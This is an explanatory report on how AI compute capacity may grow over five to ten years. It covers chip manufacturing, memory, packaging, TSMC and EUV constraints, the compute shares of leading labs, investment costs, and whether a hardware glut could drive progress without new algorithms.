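# How AI progress could continue as chip, memory and data-centre capacity expands over five to ten years

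## The question, and how AI computing power is measured

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, used by the thousand in data centres. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress, along with data and better methods. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

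Rental prices also support this. A chip normally loses value as faster ones come out. But Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, that he had seen AI developers sign two- to three-year contracts for Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, at up to $2.40 an hour. He put the cost of owning and running an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years.

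### The argument in four steps

Industries that take years to build factories sometimes respond to a shortage by building too much capacity. This could happen with AI hardware over the next five to ten years, and the surplus could matter for AI progress even if researchers were by then finding better methods more slowly.

1. AI developers want more hardware than the chip, memory and data-centre industries can supply.
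2. Those industries expand in response, but with a lag of years.
3. The new capacity may arrive after demand has cooled. The result would be a glut: more hardware than buyers want at prices that cover its full cost.
4. Developers could then use the plentiful hardware to make better models, without any new algorithms.

Each step can fail on its own. The shortage could ease before any new factory opens, because it depends on how much a few buyers will pay. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel argued that the two companies outbid others because their best models earn so much per unit of hardware, and that their bids would weaken if rules or safety worries kept those models off the market. Manufacturers may also expand too little to produce a surplus. Patel described the optics firm Carl Zeiss, whose mirrors go into the most advanced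 chip-printing machines, as slow to accept how many of those machines the world will need.

Demand may also never cool. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* mainly argues that more efficient methods make compute more worth buying, though it allows that AI hardware sales could surge and then level off, as sales of personal computers and smartphones did. On the last step, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that more computing power in initial training still improves models, but thought it plausible that progress could slow or plateau before 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short.

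The steps are not equally necessary. Better models require more hardware, but more hardware will arrive whether or not a glut follows, and a glut would only make it cheaper. The last two steps can also conflict. If demand cools because new models have disappointed their buyers, hardware will become cheap, but developers will have less money and less reason to train bigger models.

### One chip from silicon to data centre

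An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, describes the stages of making a chip like the H100.

Nvidia's engineers spend a year or longer designing a chip, then send the design files to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. In a factory called a fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat such steps hundreds of times, adding layers until the wafer holds trillions of transistors. The finest patterns need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which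 only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and tests them.

A processor die needs fast memory to be useful for AI. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They produce DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, on their own wafers, then stack the dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Its main method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The H100 package has six HBM stacks around the processor, but the most common versions use only five.

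The finished package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack. Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs usually come in racks of 72. The data centre provides networking, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

Making one more chip in an existing factory takes months. In its supply-chain estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its processor wafer about 12 weeks before it is sold, and its memory and packaging about 8 weeks before. Building more factories, the machines to fill them, and more data centres takes years. Every accelerator needs all of these parts, so output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest one. Patel has estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, requires about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

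A chip costs far less to make than it sells for. Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive spoke of a price of $30,000 to $40,000. In a glut, Nvidia could therefore cut its prices deeply before it lost money on each extra chip.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Writers on AI hardware count it in three ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more.

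A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, such as the arithmetic in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. An H100 chip has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. At that speed, one H100 would take about five years to train GPT-3, and a thousand would take less than two days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

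An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity that lets analysts add up fleets of different chips. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, comes to about 0.66 H100-equivalents.

A gigawatt of compute is the amount of AI hardware that draws one gigawatt of power. Developers often quote their capacity in gigawatts because they contract for electricity and buildings. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes. Some gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment, while others include cooling and electrical losses, which typically add between 10% and 70%.

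How much computing a gigawatt can power depends on the chips used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power each chip needs when installed in a server in a data centre, and the last column below is calculated from these figures by division.

| Chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
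| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

Suppose a company owns one gigawatt of H100s and adds one gigawatt of GB200s. Its power capacity doubles, but its peak computing speed grows by a factor of 2.8, from 690,000 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's growth in 2025 was similar. Its power capacity roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing capacity grew by a factor of about 4.5, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

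Gigawatts also track spending more closely than H100-equivalents do. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate with each generation of chips, so the power used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant, as Epoch AI points out. If spending stopped growing, the gigawatts added each year would level off, but the computing power added each year would keep rising as long as chips kept improving.

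H100-equivalents have a weakness of their own, which is that they count arithmetic and ignore memory. When a language model writes an answer it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, express the limit in a short formula:

achievable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

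When a model writes an answer, it performs few operations per byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Reading a long prompt involves many operations per byte, so the limit is the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Accelerators therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and two chips with the same rating can perform differently in use. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

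The gap is large enough to change estimates of recent growth. Epoch AI reports on its *AI chips* page that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Patel says that the chips now going into data centres deliver three to five times more performance per watt than the previous generation. The table above shows a less than twofold gain from H100 to GB200. Patel was referring to even newer chips and did not name a measure, but memory and lower-precision arithmetic probably explain part of the difference.

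### Installed stock and yearly additions

The installed stock is all the AI hardware in operation at a given time. Yearly additions are the hardware the industry produces and installs in a year. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start of the year, plus additions, minus the hardware owners retired during the year.

Even the present stock is uncertain, because chips spend time in transit and in half-finished buildings. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The estimates do not subtract retired chips, but this probably matters little for now, since most of the stock is new.

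Chip sales depend on how much computing power developers add each year, but what developers can do depends on their total stock, and the two can diverge for years. For example, developers might start with 100 units of computing power and a budget that buys 50 more in the first year. If the budget stays flat and computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is about the historical rate, they add 50, 65 and then 85 units. Their stock grows to 150, 215 and then 300 units, tripling in three years with no growth in spending. Manufacturers who had built factories for orders to double every year would be in serious trouble.

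Old chips also stay in use after new ones arrive. Epoch AI found that, for designs since Nvidia's V100, developers were still releasing frontier models trained on a typical leading chip 3.9 years after it went on sale. Owners then keep using the chips for other work, for a length of time that depends on price. In a shortage, an old H100 is still worth running, as the contracts Patel described show, but in a glut it may not earn enough to cover its electricity.

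A company's capital spending in a given year is a poor guide to how much computing capacity it adds that year. Patel noted that a good part of Google's $180 billion budget for 2026 goes on deposits for gas turbines it needs in 2028 and 2029 and on data centres for 2027.

### Training, experiments and inference

Developers divide their hardware among training, inference and experiments. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work, and it brings in the revenue. Experiments are the many smaller runs researchers use to test new designs, data and settings before they commit to a large run.

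The final training run uses little of a leading developer's hardware. Patel estimates that about 50% of such a developer's computing power goes to research, 10% to developing the actual model and 40% to inference. By his account, Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months in the initial training of its model Mythos, when it had gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI reports a broadly similar pattern at OpenAI, where research and training together used about half of the compute in 2025 and inference used the other half. In 2024, most of the compute OpenAI used for research and training went to experiments.

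The distinction between training a model and running it, known as inference, is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the work is therefore inference, so hardware that is good at inference is also useful for this kind of training.

The effect of additional hardware depends on how it is used. A bigger training run may produce a more capable model, while more inference lets an existing model spend more computation on each answer or serve more people. More experiments may lead to better algorithms, so plentiful hardware without new algorithms is more a limiting case than a likely future.

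### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Suppose one method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model to a certain test score, and a newer method needs only 5 × 10²⁴. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the ratio between the two amounts the compute-equivalent gain, which here is 2. A developer can use the new method to reach the same score with half the compute, or use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to get a model that would have needed twice as much compute under the old method.

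Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. With four times the compute and a training method that is twice as efficient, a developer can train as if it had eight times the compute and the old method. If researchers stop finding better methods, the developer still has the fourfold gain from hardware.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. Meta used 30.8 million, on faster chips, for the final run of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to several changes of method, including a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The elevenfold difference in GPU-hours is not a compute-equivalent gain, because the two models do not perform identically and the figures exclude all earlier experiments.

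The DeepSeek case also makes it harder to treat algorithms as fixed while hardware grows. Some methods save the same fraction of compute in training runs of every size, but others save little in small runs and a lot in large ones. Epoch AI places DeepSeek's most valuable changes in the second group. With these methods, more hardware increases the savings from an existing algorithm, so growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress even when the algorithms haven't changed.

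## How fast capacity has grown and where the leading labs got theirs

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI infers one from chip makers' revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It estimates how many of each type of chip the maker sold in a quarter and converts that number into H100-equivalents. Companies' reporting periods end on different dates, so Epoch AI assumes sales were spread evenly across each period and reassigns them to calendar quarters.

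It estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s, one of its Blackwell chips, at about $43,000 each in the third quarter of 2025. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so these chips added 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Other makers' figures are rougher. Epoch AI calls part of its Amazon series speculative and warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally, because they aren't based on revenue figures. The records for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024, so some of the growth Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2024 may come from wider coverage. Epoch AI considers the gap harmless because it says these makers had less than 10% of output at the start of 2024, but its own estimates for the first quarter, added up in H100-equivalents, give them about 25%.

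### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that sales of AI computing power were doubling every seven months. In October Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found slower growth. The two results differ mainly because they start at different dates. The January analysis fitted a single exponential curve to quarterly sales since the start of 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The October analysis measured growth since 2024 and found about 2.5-fold a year. The conversion is:

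doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln (growth per year)

The January curve was steeper because it included 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the January data, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Most of the increase came from Nvidia's H100 and H200 line, which rose from 32,000 to 422,000. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year. The headline figure could therefore have fallen between January and October even if the pace of growth had not changed.

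Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had booked no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. It expected $20 billion of Rubin sales in the following quarter, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shipments of Google's chips are also evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments of computing power between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

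The current rate is not unusual by past standards. In an older analysis covering only Nvidia, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, except in 2023.

At these growth rates, most of the world's stock of AI computing capacity is less than a year old. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies that about 13 million, or two-thirds, were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, they will add about 33 million more.

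Fast growth also makes installation delays matter. The estimate that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 assumes a delay of one quarter. Epoch AI based this delay partly on CoreWeave, a GPU rental company that said installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" by the end of the year. The true delay could be longer, because Nvidia may book a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives them.

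### Why the capacity to run agents grew faster

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the errors. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimated that the amount of this work the world's chips could do grew nearly twice as much as their 8-bit arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

Li measured this with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can write tokens, and it matters even more in a long task because the chip also has to fetch stored information about everything the agent has read and written so far. The links matter because a large model is spread over many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results for each token.

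The two growth rates imply that new chips do about 2.25 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as old ones. If the stock starts the year with one unit of arithmetic and one unit of agent work, it ends the year with 2.6 and 4.6 units. Assuming owners have retired no chips, the new ones supply 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of agent work, a ratio of 2.25.

Once the better chips make up most of the stock, the two measures will grow at similar rates unless the next generation again improves memory and links faster than arithmetic. For 2026, though, counts in H100-equivalents understate how much the supply of AI work has risen. Even so, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply.

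### How the largest labs outgrew the industry

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five leading AI labs had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
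| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI is the best founded because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing for the delay before installation. As a check, it also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices. This gave almost the same result for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, but a higher one for the end of 2024, 506,000 against 384,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending, although the error ranges overlap.

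Anthropic's figure comes largely from a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI widened the range to allow for bias. It also found at least 470,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, so a total above one million is plausible. Google and Meta own far more computing power than their labs use. Google assigns about half of its AI computing power to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its GPUs for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

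The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running stock if the stock was 16 million, and 51% if the delay was two quarters and the stock was only 12 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half the world's AI compute is therefore likely but not certain. Epoch AI does not break down the rest, but suggests it was used by smaller developers, by companies running freely downloadable models, and for image, biology and robotics systems.

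OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 because the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's share of it rose 1.5-fold. Measured against all chips sold, that share rose from about 6% at the end of 2024 to about 9% at the end of 2025. Only the growth in the world's stock required factories to produce more chips.

A lab can raise its share of AI compute quickly because it rents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and compete to rent capacity that these and other companies have built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis, from SpaceXAI. Together with part of a second site, the rent could reach $15 billion a year. The deal raised Anthropic's share but did not increase the world's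 stock of chips or the five labs' combined total.

Revenue pays for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late August. Spending on compute has risen with revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

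Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so threefold growth in spending would buy nearly fourfold growth in computing power. But rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more hardware. Power is another guide to capacity, and outside analysts expected each of the two labs to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that this would mean roughly another fourfold rise in H100-equivalents.

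### When the headroom runs out

A lab cannot use more than all of the world's AI compute, so at some point it can grow no faster than the industry. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with a simple calculation. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's stock, and quadruple their computing power each year while the world triples its own. Their share then grows by a third each year:

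share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

The threefold figure was right for 2025, but the world's stock now appears to be growing more slowly. Yearly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. This shortens the period considerably.

| Years after end of 2025 | Share if the world's stock triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.5-fold yearly |
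|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

At the newer growth rate, the two labs would reach 80% around the end of 2028 instead of late 2030. The starting share of 20% is slightly high, since Epoch AI's September medians give about 18% of a running stock of 16 million, but using 18% would move the dates by only a few months.

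In practice the labs would slow down well before 80%. Other companies hold much of the remaining capacity under long contracts, and the labs would have to buy them out, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Google and Meta are unlikely to hand over the chips that run their search and advertising businesses. The other large labs also want to grow, and Epoch AI notes that the headroom disappears sooner if four or five developers expand together. OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, its power capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in 2024 and 2025.

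### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the labs can no longer raise their share, their computing power can grow fourfold a year only if the world's does. Yearly additions then have to grow fourfold as well. Chips that are 30% more cost-effective each year cover part of that, and investment has to cover the rest:

growth in investment = growth in additions / 1.3

For fourfold growth, this comes to about 3.1-fold a year. Epoch AI took about $1 trillion, almost 1% of world economic output, as a plausible level of AI investment in 2027. The table starts from that sum and shows the yearly investment needed for different growth rates.

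| Growth in additions per year | Growth in investment per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.1-fold | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion |
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | $2.3 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | $1.9 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 1.3-fold | none | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

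Fourfold annual growth would cost about a quarter of today's world output by the third year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Even the current 2.5-fold pace requires investment to nearly double every year.

The 30% figure for annual chip improvement is a long-run average and may be somewhat low for recent years. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with 30% better chips, that would make capacity additions grow 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), but measured additions grew 2.5-fold. Part of the difference may be that these companies now spend a larger share of their budgets on AI. Even if chips improved by 50% a year, fourfold growth would require investment to rise about 2.7-fold annually.

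A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, spending $1 trillion would mean building about 26 gigawatts of data centres, and spending $3.1 trillion a year later would mean building about 80 gigawatts.

A lack of money has not stopped the labs so far. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic had to finance only its own part of a much larger industry. Funds are already tighter for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

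The best argument that investment could keep tripling is that the labs' revenue has grown at least as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5-fold by late August 2026. Three more years of 3.1-fold annual growth would take it from $105 billion to about $3 trillion a year, which is more than any company has ever earned but only about a tenth of the $29 trillion in the table.

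## Processor chips: lithography, wafers and packaging

More spending on AI hardware adds computing power only if factories can make more chips. The tightest limit on processor production has been moving from packaging to wafers, and by the end of the decade it may be lithography machines, which print patterns on the wafers.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, meaning those made with 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre processes. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations rather than measurements, and a lower number means that more transistors fit in the same area.

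AI companies were already using nearly all the packaging capacity, so they could not get much more by outbidding other industries, and manufacturers had to build more. The wafers were easier to get because about 88% of them went to other customers, including phone and PC makers, whom AI companies might outbid. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

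The percentages are rough. Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up to include other manufacturers, which gave a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. It calculated the four designers' share from their chip sales, the size of each die and the fraction of dies that work. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the packaging figure comes from analysts' estimates. Errors in these inputs are unlikely to explain the gap between 12% and 90%.

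TSMC's packaging capacity then grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Patel says packaging can expand faster than chipmaking because it is a much simpler process. TSMC does close to 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Chip designers have some alternatives. Nvidia has used the packaging firm Amkor, and Google and Amazon have begun to adopt Intel's method, EMIB.

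### The rush to 3-nanometre wafers

In 2026 nearly all the leading AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the general-purpose processors and networking chips in the same racks as Rubin (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis).

Makers of high-end phone and PC chips were also still using TSMC's 3-nanometre process, because most had not yet moved to 2 nanometres. Customers could not easily switch to another manufacturer. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) explains that Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC at 3 nanometres, and that designers settle most chip designs one to three years before production.

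Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. TSMC could not install more machines because it had run out of cleanroom, the filtered factory floor where they stand. Although the AI boom began at the end of 2022, the company's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

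Until new fabs open, AI companies can get more wafers only if other chip buyers give them up. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of these would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, if memory and packaging were available. At Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that many wafers would provide about two gigawatts of compute.

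Raising AI's share of 3-nanometre output from 60% to 86% increases its wafer supply by about 43% without any new capacity. AI companies can't repeat that gain at 3 nanometres, because going from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%. After 2027, growth has to come from new fabs or from displacing phone makers again at 2 nanometres.

Analysts disagree about whether packaging is still the main limit. TrendForce expected the severe packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027, and the energy data company Enverus still called packaging the main near-term bottleneck in June 2026. Chiam and colleagues thought the bottleneck was easing, and pointed out that TSMC has no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafer supply can fill. If TSMC plans the two together, wafers and packaging will be in short supply at the same time, and expanding only one will not help much.

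### TSMC's expansion plans

TSMC told a symposium in May 2026 that capacity for its 2-nanometre process and the next one, A16, would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, TrendForce reported. This would nearly triple capacity in two years. The company also forecast that its CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027.

Growth in CoWoS capacity of about 80% a year compounds to about nineteenfold over five years, but much of that growth has already happened. Epoch AI used estimates in which capacity more than doubled each year, on average, in 2024 and 2025, so growth in the remaining years must be slower for the five-year average to be near 80%. TrendForce understood TSMC's plan as an increase of over 60% by 2027.

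TSMC planned to begin ramping up five 2-nanometre fabs in 2026, which TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) describes as the most aggressive expansion in the company's history. TSMC projected that 2-nanometre capacity would grow 70% a year through 2028, and that first-year output would be 45% higher than 3-nanometre output was in its first year, according to The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026). But this growth starts from a small base because mass production began only in late 2025, and Patel said in March 2026 that the process was then suitable only for phone chips. AI demand is concentrated at 3 nanometres, where TSMC expected capacity to grow by only about 25% a year between 2022 and 2027.

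Packages are also getting bigger, which uses up some of the new packaging capacity. TSMC (2026) measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages. Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) reports that TSMC plans 14-reticle packages by 2028, each with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Each would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, so fewer than six would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Each would do far more computing than today's packages, but the number of packages will grow more slowly than the number of packaging wafers.

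### How many EUV machines a gigawatt needs

New fabs need EUV machines from ASML. Patel argued in March 2026 that these machines would become the tightest limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. His supporting calculation starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems.

A wafer made on a 3-nanometre process has about 70 printed layers, of which about 20 need EUV. A pass is one trip of a wafer through an EUV machine.

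55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The gigawatt of data-centre capacity also needs 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each needs far fewer EUV passes, about five on average, but there are enough of them to bring the total to roughly 2 million passes.

Patel assumed that an EUV machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 wafers × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes per machine per year

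2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

He rounded this to 3.5. The machines last for many years, so 3.5 of them can make the chips for a gigawatt of new capacity every year.

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to deliver about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700 in 2030.

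700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts per year

That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, because reaching it would require using every EUV machine in the world for AI, leaving none for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. Patel compared it with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, which is about a quarter of that limit.

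### What moves the ceiling

The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts per year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures: 700 machines, all making AI chips | 200 |
| Only machines delivered by the end of 2029 count (about 600) | about 170 |
| ASML raises output by 30% every year from 2027 to 2030 (about 860 machines) | about 250 |
| Every machine works 50% faster | 300 |
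| AI gets 30% of EUV passes | 60 |

The second row may be the fairest starting point, because a machine delivered in 2030 will contribute little to that year's output. ASML has to take each machine apart, ship it and reassemble it at the customer's fab, which takes many months, and chips then take months to make.

Machine speed is the most uncertain of these assumptions. ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed, a gigawatt would need about 1.1 machines, and the ceiling would be above 600 gigawatts. Actual speeds are lower, partly because many machines are older and slower and some layers need more light than the standard dose used for the ratings.

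As a rough check, production in 2025 fits Patel's rate much better than the rated speed. Enverus' *The Binding Constraint* (2026) estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of all EUV passes that year, equivalent to the work of 50 to 75 machines out of 250 to 300. Those machines would have made enough chips for 14 to 21 gigawatts at Patel's rate, or 45 to 68 gigawatts at the rated speed. The roughly 13 million H100-equivalents sold that year would draw between 11 gigawatts, if they were all as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, and 19 gigawatts, if they were all H100s.

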